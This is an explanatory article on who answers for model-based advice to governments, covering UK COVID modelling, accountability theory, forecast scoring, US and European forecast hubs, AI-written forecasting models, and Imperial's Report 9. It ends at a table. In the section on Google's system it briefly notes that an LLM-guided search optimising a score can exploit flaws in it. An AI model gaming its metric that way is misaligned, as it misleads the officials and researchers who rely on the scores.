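# Accountability for model-based advice to governments, from pandemic forecasts to AI advisers

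## What model-based advice is and who answers for it

Model-based advice is advice to a decision-maker that relies on a model, a simplified mathematical description of some part of the world. Finance ministries use models of the economy, and health ministries use models of infectious disease. Ministers can rarely check the calculations themselves, so they depend on the people who made them and those who passed them on. During the COVID-19 pandemic, such advice informed decisions about school closures, stay-at-home orders and reopening dates. More recently, governments have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) systems that draft analysis and recommendations on almost any subject. In both cases, it can be hard to establish who must explain advice that turns out badly.

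The United Kingdom has an unusually full record of model-based advice. Its government got most of its epidemic modelling from university teams and published the papers, and a public inquiry later questioned the scientists and the ministers.

### How an epidemic model works

The simplest epidemic models sort a population into three groups: people who are susceptible to the infection, people who are infectious, and people who have recovered and cannot catch it again for now. The computer keeps a count of each group and moves some people along every day, following two rules:

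new infections per day = β × I × S/N

recoveries per day = γ × I

Here, I is the number of infectious people, S the number still susceptible, and N the total population. β is the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and 1/γ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, the number of people one case infects at the start of an outbreak. If someone is infectious for five days and infects 0.4 people a day, R0 is 2.

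As people recover, or as restrictions reduce contact, each case infects fewer others. R is the average number each case currently infects. Above 1 the epidemic grows, and below 1 it shrinks. Neil Ferguson is an epidemiologist whose Imperial College London team supplied several of the UK's models. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023), he writes that to bring R down to 1, measures must block half of all transmission if R0 is 2, and three quarters if R0 is 4. The general formula is 1 − 1/R0. Small differences in R also compound. Ten rounds of infection turn 100 new cases into about 620 at an R of 1.2, and into nearly 5,800 at an R of 1.5 unless growing immunity slows the spread first.

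Working models add age groups, vaccination, hospital stays and a delay between catching the virus and passing it on. Some simulate every individual, with households, schools and workplaces, which takes much more computing power. None of this detail solves the problem of predicting behaviour. Ferguson explained that modellers typically hold behaviour constant except where a policy changes it, because nobody has a good quantitative understanding of how people will react. Someone therefore has to enter by hand how much more people will mix once a restriction ends. Even the starting point is out of date, because most of the UK's weekly official estimates of R described transmission two to three weeks earlier.

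### Four statements about one epidemic

Suppose a new virus is spreading in a country where hospitals admit 200 patients a day. The government has limited social gatherings and plans to lift the limits on 1 June. Its modellers could make four different kinds of statement, the last a year later.

- A forecast: "Two weeks from today, daily admissions will lie between 240 and 420, with 95% probability."
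- A scenario: "If the limits end on 1 June and contacts then rise by half, admissions will peak at about 2,000 a day in August."
- A reasonable worst-case scenario: "With no countermeasures at all, admissions could realistically reach 6,000 a day, and hospitals should plan for that."
- A counterfactual estimate: "Had the limits ended on 1 May, 9,000 more people would have gone to hospital."

Anyone can check the forecast by waiting two weeks and counting the patients. It can be fairly precise because most of those patients have already caught the virus when it is made. Graham Medley, who chaired the UK government's committee of epidemic modellers, put the limit of valid forecasting at one or two generations of transmission. In *A consensus of evidence*, Medley (2022) argued that accurate prediction beyond that is impossible because it would require accurately predicting how people behave.

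Critics can check the scenario directly only if the limits end on 1 June and contacts rise by half. Otherwise they can question whether those assumptions were sensible, but they cannot judge the scenario by the August figure alone. Admissions far below 6,000 would not refute the worst case either, since the point of planning for it is to avoid it. But admissions of 8,000 would show that somebody had misjudged what was realistic.

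Observation cannot confirm a counterfactual estimate, and the estimate can depend on the period it covers. Medley gave the example of England's first lockdown. Imposing the same restrictions earlier, for the same length of time, would have prevented more deaths in the first wave, but a smaller first wave would have made later waves more likely and larger.

Real outputs do not always fit these categories. From September 2020 the UK's modellers issued "medium-term projections", which extended current trends for three to six weeks, assuming nothing would change. The committee stated in its papers that these were neither forecasts nor predictions. Medley called them a mixture, because infections that had already happened largely determined the first two weeks. Ministers saw one continuous line on the chart, and they often read scenarios as forecasts.

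### From the modeller to the public: June 2021

In February 2021 the UK government set out a "Roadmap" for lifting England's Covid restrictions in four steps. Step 4, which would end most legal limits on social contact, could come on 21 June at the earliest. By early June the delta variant had become dominant, and modellers estimated that its R was 40% to 80% higher than that of its predecessor, alpha.

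Teams at Imperial, the University of Warwick and the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) simulated what Step 4 would do. SPI-M-O's *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021) lists the numbers they had to choose. Imperial assumed that two AstraZeneca doses gave 55% protection against infection by delta, while LSHTM assumed 62% and Warwick 71%. The Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the government, supplied a scenario for the speed of vaccination, which might not be the most likely one. In the central scenarios, the Warwick and LSHTM modellers also assumed that no government would ever reintroduce social distancing.

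These choices greatly affected the results. When the Warwick team lowered the vaccines' assumed effectiveness against hospital admission from 95% to 86%, the projected peak tripled. That change nearly triples the share of vaccinated people left unprotected, from 5 in 100 to 14.

SPI-M-O, the committee that Medley chaired, compared the teams' results. Its members challenged one another's assumptions ("tell me why I'm wrong" became a stock phrase), but Medley noted that civil servants largely wrote the resulting statement, for other civil servants. On 9 June the committee reported that the coming wave could be considerably smaller or larger than earlier ones, and that it could not determine with confidence whether the wave would put unsustainable pressure on hospitals. It was much more confident that a four-week delay would cut the peak in admissions by around a third to a half, whatever the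 size of the peak. The teams agreed on this partly because they all assumed that transmission would fall in the school holidays, and a four-week delay pushed reopening into them.

The statement went next to SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, which combines evidence from several sciences. Hallett (2025), the judge who chaired the public inquiry, found in her report *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* that SAGE's minutes, its official written output, left out minority opinions and only occasionally included confidence ratings for conclusions. She still judged the search for consensus effective on balance. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, had argued that a prime minister faced with a range of opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person.

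SAGE's advice reached ministers through two people, the chief scientific adviser Patrick Vallance and the chief medical officer Chris Whitty. They tried to convey the spread of opinion in spoken briefings, which helped only those who were in the room or saw a record. SAGE heard little back, and modellers cannot correct the misuse of a number if they never learn how officials used it. James Rubin, who co-chaired SAGE's group on behaviour, told the inquiry that the group's advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole". Ferguson never had a meeting or a written exchange with a minister during the pandemic.

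Ministers agreed on 13 June to wait four weeks. The next day officials set out the reasoning in the COVID-19 Taskforce's *COVID-19 Response* (2021), a paper for the ministers' committee. Its main text states that delay would lower the peak by 30–50%. The paper acknowledges only in an annex that nobody could know whether the wave would be smaller or larger than earlier ones. That order is defensible because the percentage was the more reliable finding, but a minister who read only the main text would have learned how much a delay would help without learning how uncertain the size of the wave was. The emphasis had also changed. SPI-M-O had written that even two weeks would have a significant effect, whereas the Taskforce wrote that a delay shorter than four weeks would significantly reduce the benefit. Both statements can be true, but SPI-M-O's gives more support to a shorter delay.

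The advice that reached the public mostly omitted the lower half of the range. The MP Rebecca Harris (2021) presented the delay as a chance to "save many thousands of lives". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that experts feared hospital admissions on the scale of the first wave. The Independent reported that more than 40,000 people could die that summer even with the delay. Each statement had a basis in the modelling, but none conveyed that the wave might also be considerably smaller than the last.

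### Why a heeded warning can look like a failed prediction

In the invented country, the minister hears that admissions will peak at 2,000 a day if the limits end on 1 June, and keeps them until July. Admissions peak at 900. A newspaper reports that the modellers were out by more than a factor of two, but their figure was for a 1 June reopening, which the minister delayed because of their warning. As Medley put it, policies respond to the epidemic and also change it. A warning can also change the outcome without a government order, if people hear it and stay at home.

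Modellers whose numbers were simply wrong can also use this defence, so it is convincing only if they stated their conditions beforehand and there is something else to check. Critics can compare the outcome with a scenario for the policy the government adopted. They can test single assumptions, such as the effectiveness of a vaccine, against later data. They can also rerun the model with the actual policy, although the resulting counterfactual estimate will still have all the model's faults.

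In June 2021 the modellers simulated both an immediate reopening and a four-week delay. *Prime Minister confirms move to Step 4* records that the reopening, known as Step 4, went ahead on 19 July, so the delayed scenarios are the fair ones to compare with what happened. A week before reopening, Boris Johnson said in the *PM statement at coronavirus press conference* (2021) that infections so far were in the middle of the scientists' projected range and deaths were at the lower end. That could not show what would have happened if the reopening had gone ahead in June.

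### Who answers, to whom and for what

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. This meaning is narrower than the common use of the word as general praise for good government, and an observer can look for it in practice. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or a professional body, can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from public embarrassment to a fine or a forced resignation. Publishing documents does not meet the definition, because publication alone obliges nobody to question them.

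By this definition, the people in the June 2021 chain were in very different positions. Ministers answered to Parliament for the decision, and Parliament can question them and call for their resignation. The modellers answered mainly to their peers, for the soundness of their methods. They often faced consequences from outside without a chance to explain themselves. For example, Hallett recorded heavy criticism from the press and some politicians when events did not match the scenarios of autumn 2020. The inquiry could question witnesses and publish a judgement, but it had to leave action on its recommendations to governments.

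Now suppose that the delay had proved a costly mistake. The Cabinet Office supplied the vaccination schedule, academics chose the figures for vaccine effectiveness, a committee agreed the summary, officials decided what went into the annex, and ministers weighed the result against lost income and liberty. Each could give a reasonable account of their own part. Political scientists call this the problem of many hands. Bovens described four ways for a forum to deal with it:

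- hold the organisation responsible as a single body;
- hold the person at the top responsible for everything below;
- hold every member responsible for the whole;
- hold each individual responsible for their own contribution.

British ministers answer to Parliament in the second way, which quickly identifies who is responsible but may punish someone for an error they could not have detected. Bovens considered the last way the fairest, but it requires a record of who contributed what. Consensus advice makes such a record harder to keep, partly by design. Medley listed shared responsibility among the benefits of consensus because it protects individual scientists. Outside emergencies, the modelling committee continues as a standing group, SPI-M. Under its current terms of reference (SPI-M, 2026), two named chairs jointly sign off its outputs, so forums have someone to question about the science.

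There may still be nobody who takes responsibility for the value judgement. SPI-M's remit excludes proportionality and value for money, and Medley held that trading off jobs, freedom and health is not a matter for science. Ministers said they were "following the science" so often that the BBC's Triggle called it a mantra. If scientists say they only supply evidence and ministers say they only follow it, neither group has to defend the amount of risk the country accepted.

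A bad outcome does not show that anyone acted badly, because both sound and careless decisions can end well or badly. To judge conduct, a forum has to ask what each person knew at the time and what they passed on.

### Advice from a language model

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. It can advise on a wider range of subjects than an epidemic model. The equations above contain nothing about the hospitality trade or the law, but an LLM asked whether to delay Step 4 can produce a memo within a minute or so that covers infections, legal powers, business losses and public opinion. The memo is equally fluent on every subject, so its style doesn't show the reader which parts rest on limited knowledge.

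An LLM's advice also comes with no explicit list of assumptions. A critic of the June 2021 advice could look up the assumed values of 55%, 62% and 71% and dispute them. An LLM's answer depends on billions of numerical settings, which were adjusted in training and which no person chose individually. A user can ask for the assumptions behind an answer, and the reply may be useful, but it is also generated text and may not match what produced the advice. The difference narrows when an LLM writes and runs its own epidemic model, because people can inspect the code, but the choice of model and the wording of the conclusion are still the LLM's output.

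An LLM can do in one step what modellers, a committee and a secretariat did in June 2021, which removes several points at which a person might have objected. It can also generate a justification on request, but it cannot lose a post or a reputation, so the company that built it, the department that adopted it, or the official who passed the memo on has to answer for its advice, in Bovens's sense.

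## How accurate the pandemic forecasts were

Forecasts are the easiest kind of modelling to check, because the outcome is known within weeks. From April 2020, research teams in the United States sent weekly COVID-19 forecasts to a public archive, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. A laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran it with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Statisticians have since scored millions of its entries. These scores give a fairer picture of the modellers than their most famous misses do, but they begin in late April 2020, after most states had ordered people to stay at home.

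### Scoring a range

Almost any single-number forecast will turn out wrong, so the hub asked for ranges. Suppose a team publishes a 95% prediction interval for every state each week. Its coverage is the share of those intervals that contained the number later reported. Coverage close to 95% means that the team was well calibrated, and coverage of 60% means that it was badly overconfident. But a team could reach 95% by publishing a range from zero to a million in 19 weeks out of 20 and nonsense in the twentieth, so statisticians also use a score that penalises width:

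interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × d

Here l and u are the lower and upper ends of the interval, α is the probability left outside it, and d is the distance by which the outcome missed the interval (zero if it fell inside). Lower scores are better. For an 80% interval, α is 0.2, so each unit of d adds 10 points to the score.

Two hypothetical teams forecast a hospital's weekly admissions. Both expect 100, but the confident team gives an 80% interval of 90–110 and the cautious team gives 60–140. Each team's score is the width of its interval, plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If 100 patients arrive, the confident team scores 20 and the cautious team 80. If 130 arrive, the confident team scores 20 + 10 × 20 = 220, while the cautious team still scores 80. If these were the only possible outcomes, the narrow interval would have the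 better average score if 130 came up less than 30% of the time. A team that thinks both outcomes are equally likely should therefore publish the wide interval. Statisticians call a score "proper" when forecasters can expect their best result by reporting what they really believe.

Hub teams submitted many intervals at once. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to combine them into one number, the weighted interval score (WIS):

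WIS = 1/(K + ½) × [½ × |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) × ISₖ]

In this formula y is the outcome, m the team's median forecast, K the number of intervals and ISₖ the interval score of each. Death forecasts had 11 intervals, from 10% to 98%. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the 2/α in the interval score, so an outcome outside a given interval adds one point for each unit of the miss, and an extreme outcome adds points for several intervals. With no intervals at all, the formula reduces to the ordinary error, |y − m|. For the two teams above, with a median and one interval each, the scores are:

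| Forecast | Interval score if 100 arrive | Interval score if 130 arrive | WIS if 100 arrive | WIS if 130 arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–110 | 20 | 220 | 1.3 | 24.7 |
| 60–140 | 80 | 80 | 5.3 | 15.3 |

The WIS is measured in patients or deaths, so it is larger in big states and at the height of a wave. To make fair comparisons, analysts divide a team's score by that of a naive baseline, which repeats last week's number for every future week and bases its range on past week-to-week changes. The result is called the relative WIS, and a value below 1 means the team's forecasts scored better than the baseline.

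### The IHME model in the first weeks

The hub's scores do not cover the most prominent American forecasts of March and April 2020, which were made too early to be included. On 26 March the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, projected about 81,000 American deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range of 38,000 to 162,000. Five days later Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response, cited IHME's curves at a televised briefing where she presented an expected toll of 100,000 to 240,000 deaths.

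IHME's researchers at first fitted a bell-shaped curve to the deaths reported in each state, rather than simulating how people infect one another. They estimated the timing of the peak from places where the epidemic was further along, initially Wuhan in China. This gave officials what they wanted, a peak date for every state and estimates of the hospital beds and ventilators needed. But a symmetrical curve falls as quickly as it rises, and in much of the country deaths fell more slowly than they had risen.

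On 8 April IHME lowered its projection to about 60,000 deaths by early August, with a range of 31,000 to 127,000. The country passed 60,000 reported deaths before the end of April and 150,000 by early August. On 4 May IHME moved to a method that included a transmission model, and its projection nearly doubled, from about 72,000 in late April to about 134,000.

IHME had a partial defence, because its April forecasts assumed that social distancing would last until the end of May, and several states reopened earlier. Early reopening could excuse a poor forecast for August, but not one for the following day. *Learning as We Go* (Marchant et al., 2020) compared IHME's early next-day forecasts for each state with the deaths reported. The number of deaths fell outside the 95% interval as much as 70% of the time, when it should have done so about 5% of the time. The intervals were therefore almost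 no help in judging how bad the next day could be.

### Deaths: a useful record with narrow ranges

Cramer and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored weekly death forecasts from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They compared 27 models, forecasting one to four weeks ahead, with a naive baseline that repeated the previous week's count with a sensible range around it. Eighteen models scored better than the baseline, two of them by only 1%, and the other nine did no better.

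The hub's own ensemble, which combined the eligible forecasts each week, was the most accurate, with a relative WIS of 0.61, or 39% less error than the baseline. The best model from a single team, UMass-MechBayes, scored 0.63. The ensemble stood out for its consistency. It made the single best forecast less often than any other model, but it was the only one to rank in the top half for more than three quarters of the outcomes it forecast, and the only one to beat the baseline in every state and territory.

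Most of the forecast ranges were too narrow. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. For half of the 28 models, counting the baseline, that figure was 78% or lower, and for three it was only about a third. IHME's later model shows why accuracy and calibration need separate checks. Its error was 21% lower than the baseline's, but its 95% intervals contained the outcome only 59% of the time. An official could have trusted its central estimate within limits, but would have underestimated how far off it might be.

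Errors also grew the further ahead teams forecast. Forecasts four weeks ahead had around 76% more error than those one week ahead. Two teams regularly forecast 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their error was 2.9 to 4 times as large at 20 weeks as at one week. The largest part of the increase came from underprediction, because the teams had not allowed enough for the chance that deaths would rise again. Yet more models had a better average score than the baseline at four weeks (19) than at one week (11). Last week's number is a much poorer guide to next month than to next week, so modellers could improve on it more at four weeks, even though their forecasts were less accurate.

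Averages over 18 months don't show how accurate the forecasts were in the weeks that mattered most. Cramer and colleagues looked at waves in particular states and found that models generally predicted too few deaths as a wave rose and too many as it fell. In North Dakota in late 2020 and Florida in the summer of 2021, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained the outcome at least 95% of the time but were very wide.

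Judging models only on the weeks when a surge came would be unfair, because a team that predicted a surge every week would score well despite its false alarms.

### Cases: failure at the turning points

Reported cases give an earlier signal than deaths, so forecasts of cases could be more useful to officials. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts made between the summer of 2020 and December 2021. About 97% were for individual counties, although they describe the forecasts as state-level in their abstract. Only 7 of 22 models beat the baseline for states and territories, and 11 did so for the country as a whole. Some teams' 95% intervals contained the outcome as little as 23% of the time. No team's 50% intervals, which should contain half of the outcomes, contained more than 36%.

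The forecasts did worst when cases were rising fast. In November 2020, at the start of the winter wave, the ensemble's 95% intervals for the states contained the number of cases later reported less than half the time, even one week ahead. Coverage also fell below 50% as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. After these repeated failures, the CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, as Omicron spread, the reported number fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every forecast horizon. The agency could base its decision to stop on measured accuracy only because the hub had kept dated copies of the forecasts to score.

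Several things make turning points hard to forecast. Teams forecasting deaths can look at recent cases, because many of the people who will die have already tested positive, but teams forecasting cases have no equally reliable early signal. People also change their behaviour as a wave grows, and only 3 of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues examined assumed any such change. Teams tended to extend the recent trend, and they predicted an increase most often for weeks that turned out to be the peak.

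Overconfidence increased the scoring penalty for these errors. The baseline always predicts a flat line, which is the wrong shape whenever cases are rising or falling, yet it outscored most teams in both situations purely because its ranges were wider. Many teams had therefore modelled the epidemic better than the baseline but lost the advantage because their ranges were too narrow.

### Why combining models helps, and when it does not

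Suppose three models forecast 80, 110 and 140 deaths, and 100 people die. The models' errors are 20, 10 and 40, an average of about 23. The average of the three forecasts is 110, which is wrong by only 10 because the low forecast partly offsets the two high ones. If the forecasts had been 130, 140 and 150, their average would have been wrong by 40, the same as the models' average error. Averaging therefore helps when models err in different directions, but not when they all make the same mistake, such as missing the start of a wave.

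A single absurd forecast can also distort an average. If a data fault had led the third team to forecast 1,400 instead of 140, the average would have risen to 530, but the median, the middle of the three, would have stayed at 110. From late July 2020 the hub took the median of all teams' forecasts at each probability level. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, compared the two methods on about 18 months of hub data. The median had 7% less error than the average for weekly deaths and 43% less for cumulative deaths.

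The results from Europe were similar. *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Katharine Sherratt and colleagues, 2023) scored a year of forecasts for 32 countries, starting in March 2021. The European hub's ensemble did better than 83% of the participating models' forecasts of cases and 91% of their forecasts of deaths. Its case forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they were made, while its death forecasts were about equally accurate up to four weeks ahead. Combining the models by median instead of mean affected the ensemble's accuracy more than any way of weighting them.

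Giving more weight to teams with a good recent record has not reliably made combined forecasts more accurate. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, tested six weighting schemes on three seasons of American flu forecasts. In 2024–25, a weighted average of the national forecasts had 20% less error than the plain median. In 2022–23, the same scheme did worse than the naive baseline, and two related schemes had about two and a half times the baseline's error. A team may do best one month because its model suits a rising epidemic, and the weights then favour that model just as the epidemic starts to decline.

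One team's model, LNQ-ens1, forecast cases more accurately than the American ensemble. It was also an ensemble, made of three machine-learning models, and the team chose the weights by hand each week. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so nobody knows whether its model would have stayed more accurate during them.

Like the consensus statements of the UK's modelling committee, an ensemble forecast has no single team as its author. Unlike the committee, the hubs store each team's forecast under its name with the date of submission, so a forum can later establish who contributed what, as Bovens's individual responsibility requires.

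### Had forecasting failed?

In 2020 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and the statisticians Sally Cripps and Martin Tanner published *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*. They blamed poor data, wrong assumptions, results that changed greatly with small changes in the inputs, a lack of transparency, groupthink and selective reporting. One of their examples was a projection of more than 23,000 deaths in Georgia within a month of the state's reopening; the actual number was 896. They argued that governments had imposed severe restrictions partly on the basis of such figures and therefore also had to weigh the harms of those restrictions. Cripps and Tanner had also worked on the analysis of IHME's next-day forecasts.

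Nassim Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Pasquale Cirillo replied in the same journal with *On single point forecasts for fat-tailed variables*. A quantity is fat-tailed when rare extreme values dominate its average, as they do in the death tolls of past pandemics. They argued that a single number is nearly useless as a forecast of such a quantity, so the failure of such a forecast is weak evidence about whether precautions were wise. A government may sensibly act on a small chance of catastrophe, just as a household may sensibly buy fire insurance even if its house never burns.

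The two sides were partly answering different questions. Taleb and his co-authors defended acting early under uncertainty, but that does not excuse a team whose 95% ranges miss the actual outcome most of the time. Ioannidis and his co-authors gave good evidence of bad forecasts, but some of their examples were conditional projections, and a collection of failures cannot show how often forecasters succeed. Measuring that requires a complete record of forecasts, including those for uneventful weeks, and such a record barely existed when they wrote.

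The hub's record supports the critics' charge for cases, where most models were less accurate than the baseline and the forecast ranges were unreliable in every major wave. It contradicts the charge for deaths up to four weeks ahead, where the ensemble cut error by 39% and its ranges were only slightly too narrow. The record can't settle whether the charge holds for the decisions of March 2020. The critics also recommended that forecasters publish probabilities instead of single numbers and that others keep testing the models against their results, and the hubs did much of this.

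### Flu and COVID-19 forecasts since the pandemic

Forecasting hubs have become a routine part of public health. The CDC has run the FluSight flu forecasting challenges since 2013. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) describes a European hub that has covered flu-like illness and other respiratory infections in 26 countries since 2023.

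Flu was difficult to forecast in the first seasons after the pandemic. In *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons*, Mathis and colleagues (2024) found that 6 of 23 models beat the baseline in the first season and 12 of 18 in the second. The ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Forecasts have improved since, according to figures from Frutos and colleagues. For national hospital admissions, the plain ensemble's error was about 30% below the baseline's in 2022–23, 26% below in 2023–24 and 44% below in 2024–25. Coverage of its 95% intervals rose from 81% to 91% and then 92%. In England in winter 2024–25, the official flu ensemble had less than half the average error of the individual models, according to *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England* (2026), although admissions around the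 peak were again the hardest to predict. For COVID-19, which changed slowly that winter, the ensemble was slightly worse than the average model.

In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) compared statistical, machine-learning, mechanistic (transmission-simulating) and hybrid models over ten seasons and found that no type was consistently the best. The ensemble, which combined forecasts from multiple teams, was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had participated longer tended to be more accurate, although this may be partly because weak teams drop out. Some researchers now test time-series foundation models, which are neural networks trained on large collections of time series before being applied to a particular disease. *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting* (2026), which compares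 17 deep-learning models, describes the role of foundation models in operational forecasting as still unclear.

### Forecasting models written by AI

Google has taken a different approach, in which a large language model (LLM) writes the forecasting software instead of predicting how many people will fall ill (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025, *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*). The system runs the program on past data and calculates its WIS, and the LLM then rewrites the code to improve the score. A search procedure keeps many versions and decides which to develop further, so the system can return to an earlier one when a line of changes stops helping. Researchers can add ideas from published papers or ask for a hybrid of two existing models.

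Aygün and colleagues tested the system retrospectively on COVID-19 hospital admissions in the 2024–25 season. For each forecasting period, it selected the program that had done best over the previous six weeks. Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the CDC hub's ensemble, an improvement of 11% based on the unrounded scores.

The comparison was unintentionally unfair. Hospitals report late and correct their figures, so the latest figure available on the day of a forecast often changes afterwards. The hub's teams had worked from the original figures, while Google's programs had the corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026) reanalysed the results in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, using data that Google's researchers supplied. The two sets of forecasts were equally accurate where the latest figure later changed by 1% or less, but Google's had 31% less error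 where it changed by more than a quarter. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week, those with the largest corrections, accounted for a fifth of the reported advantage. Bracher and Funk concluded that access to the corrected figures explained virtually all of the gain, but added that equalling the ensemble was still impressive for an automated system.

Forecasting before anyone knows the outcome rules out such leaks. Google's researchers did this in 2025–26 with a revised system, which combined several AI-written models instead of selecting one. Every week, they submitted its forecasts to the American hubs for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of severe chest infections in babies and older people. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system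 consistently matched or outperformed the hubs' ensembles. According to Bracher and Funk, it topped the leaderboard for all three diseases.

This is strong evidence that AI can now write epidemic forecasting models at least as good as those of expert teams. But it covers only one season, and rankings change a lot from year to year. It also concerns diseases with regular data and a clear score, both of which would be scarcer early in a new pandemic, although the system coped with RSV despite little past data. A search that optimises a score can also exploit flaws in it, and Martinson and colleagues had to choose their measure carefully to prevent this.

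The CDC already uses an AI-written model, submitted by Google, in a flu forecast that it issues under its own name. The agency explains in *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* that its state charts show only forecasts included in the official ensemble, and the charts it published for mid-February include Google's model (CDC, 2026). Accountability is simpler here than for a chatbot's memo because the forecasts have dates, a named organisation submits them, and the hub scores them every week. These scores don't establish whether a language model can judge its own certainty on questions that aren't scored.

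### Accuracy and better decisions

A good score does not show that a forecast helped anyone. In the earlier example, if 130 patients arrive in a week at a hospital that can admit 150, the confident team's range of 90–110 earns a terrible score, but the hospital copes whichever team its managers believed. If the hospital can admit only 120, managers who relied on that range would see no need to prepare, and ten patients would have no bed. Managers who relied on the cautious team's range would have known that they might run out of beds. Each forecast's WIS is the same in both cases because the score does not account for capacity. The WIS also treats a forecast that is 20 too high like one that is 20 too low, although a hospital usually suffers more from having too few beds than too many.

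Lopez and colleagues point out that death forecasts proved more reliable than case forecasts but do less to guide a quick response, because deaths lag behind infections. By the time a forecast shows deaths starting to rise, many of the infections that lead to them have already happened.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. The American hub asked teams to allow for every possible change in policy and behaviour, but most teams based their forecasts on assumptions about both. A forecast could therefore score badly because it prompted a useful change in either. Cramer and colleagues acknowledge this feedback loop, but their scores cannot correct for it, because the hub did not record what officials had planned to do before they saw the forecasts.

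## Scenarios checked against what happened

Analysts could score millions of pandemic forecasts because they could compare each one with whatever happened next. A scenario applies only if its assumptions hold, and usually at least one fails. Scoring scenarios like forecasts would penalise modellers whenever a government changed its plans, and would sometimes reward them for two mistakes that cancelled out.

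### Two sources of error

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a scenario can differ from the outcome. Its assumptions may not have come true, or the model may have been wrong even given those assumptions.

Suppose a country's hospitals admit a steady 200 patients a day, so R is 1. Modellers publish a scenario in which reopening raises people's contacts by 30%. In their simple model, R also rises by 30%, to 1.3, and admissions multiply by 1.3 with each round of infection. After six rounds, roughly a month, admissions reach 200 × 1.3⁶, or about 965 a day.

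The country reopens, and a month later hospitals are admitting 450 patients a day. A survey finds that contacts rose by only 10%. With that figure, the same model gives 200 × 1.1⁶, or about 354. The error now splits in two:

published − observed = (published − rerun) + (rerun − observed)

965 − 450 = (965 − 354) + (354 − 450)

515 = 611 − 96

The wrong assumption about contacts raised the scenario's figure by 611 admissions, while the model itself underestimated admissions by 96. Someone who saw only the published figure would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates the size of epidemics. If admissions had reached 965 although contacts rose by only 10%, the published figure would have been exactly right, even though the model underestimated admissions by 611.

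The split requires working code, a measurement of what people did, and a decision about what counts as an assumption. If a new variant drives admissions up, one analyst may say that the scenario assumed no new variant, and another that the model should have allowed for one.

### Report 9

The best-known scenarios of the pandemic came from Imperial College London on 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first lockdown. In *Report 9*, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020) asked which combinations of measures could keep demand for hospital care within capacity before a vaccine existed. They compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which pushes R below 1 and keeps it there. They did not analyse the economic or ethical consequences of either.

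Their program, later named CovidSim, simulated every person in Great Britain and the United States. The team had built it for pandemic flu. They set R0 at 2.4 and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. They estimated from Chinese data that 0.9% of infected people would die and 4.4% would need a hospital bed, and they assumed that half of critical care patients would die. They also had to guess how people would behave. For example, they assumed that half of households would comply with a request to quarantine and that contacts within those households would double.

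Imperial College London's Report 9 projected that with no control measures and no change in behaviour, a scenario it called unlikely, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. As a rough check on the British figure, 81% of 65 million people multiplied by a fatality rate of 0.9% gives about 470,000 deaths. The report gave no range for its headline figure, but its 95% range for the fatality rate, 0.4% to 1.4%, would put deaths between about 210,000 and 740,000 by the same arithmetic.

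The best mitigation package combined isolating people with symptoms, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s. In the model, it halved deaths and cut peak demand for critical care by two thirds, but about 250,000 people still died and peak demand was still eight times what hospitals could meet. The team therefore recommended suppression. They simulated it over two years, with distancing switched on whenever weekly critical-care cases passed a threshold and off when they fell. The ranges below come from varying that threshold.

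| R0 | Deaths in Great Britain with no measures | Isolation, household quarantine and general distancing | The same, plus school and university closures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

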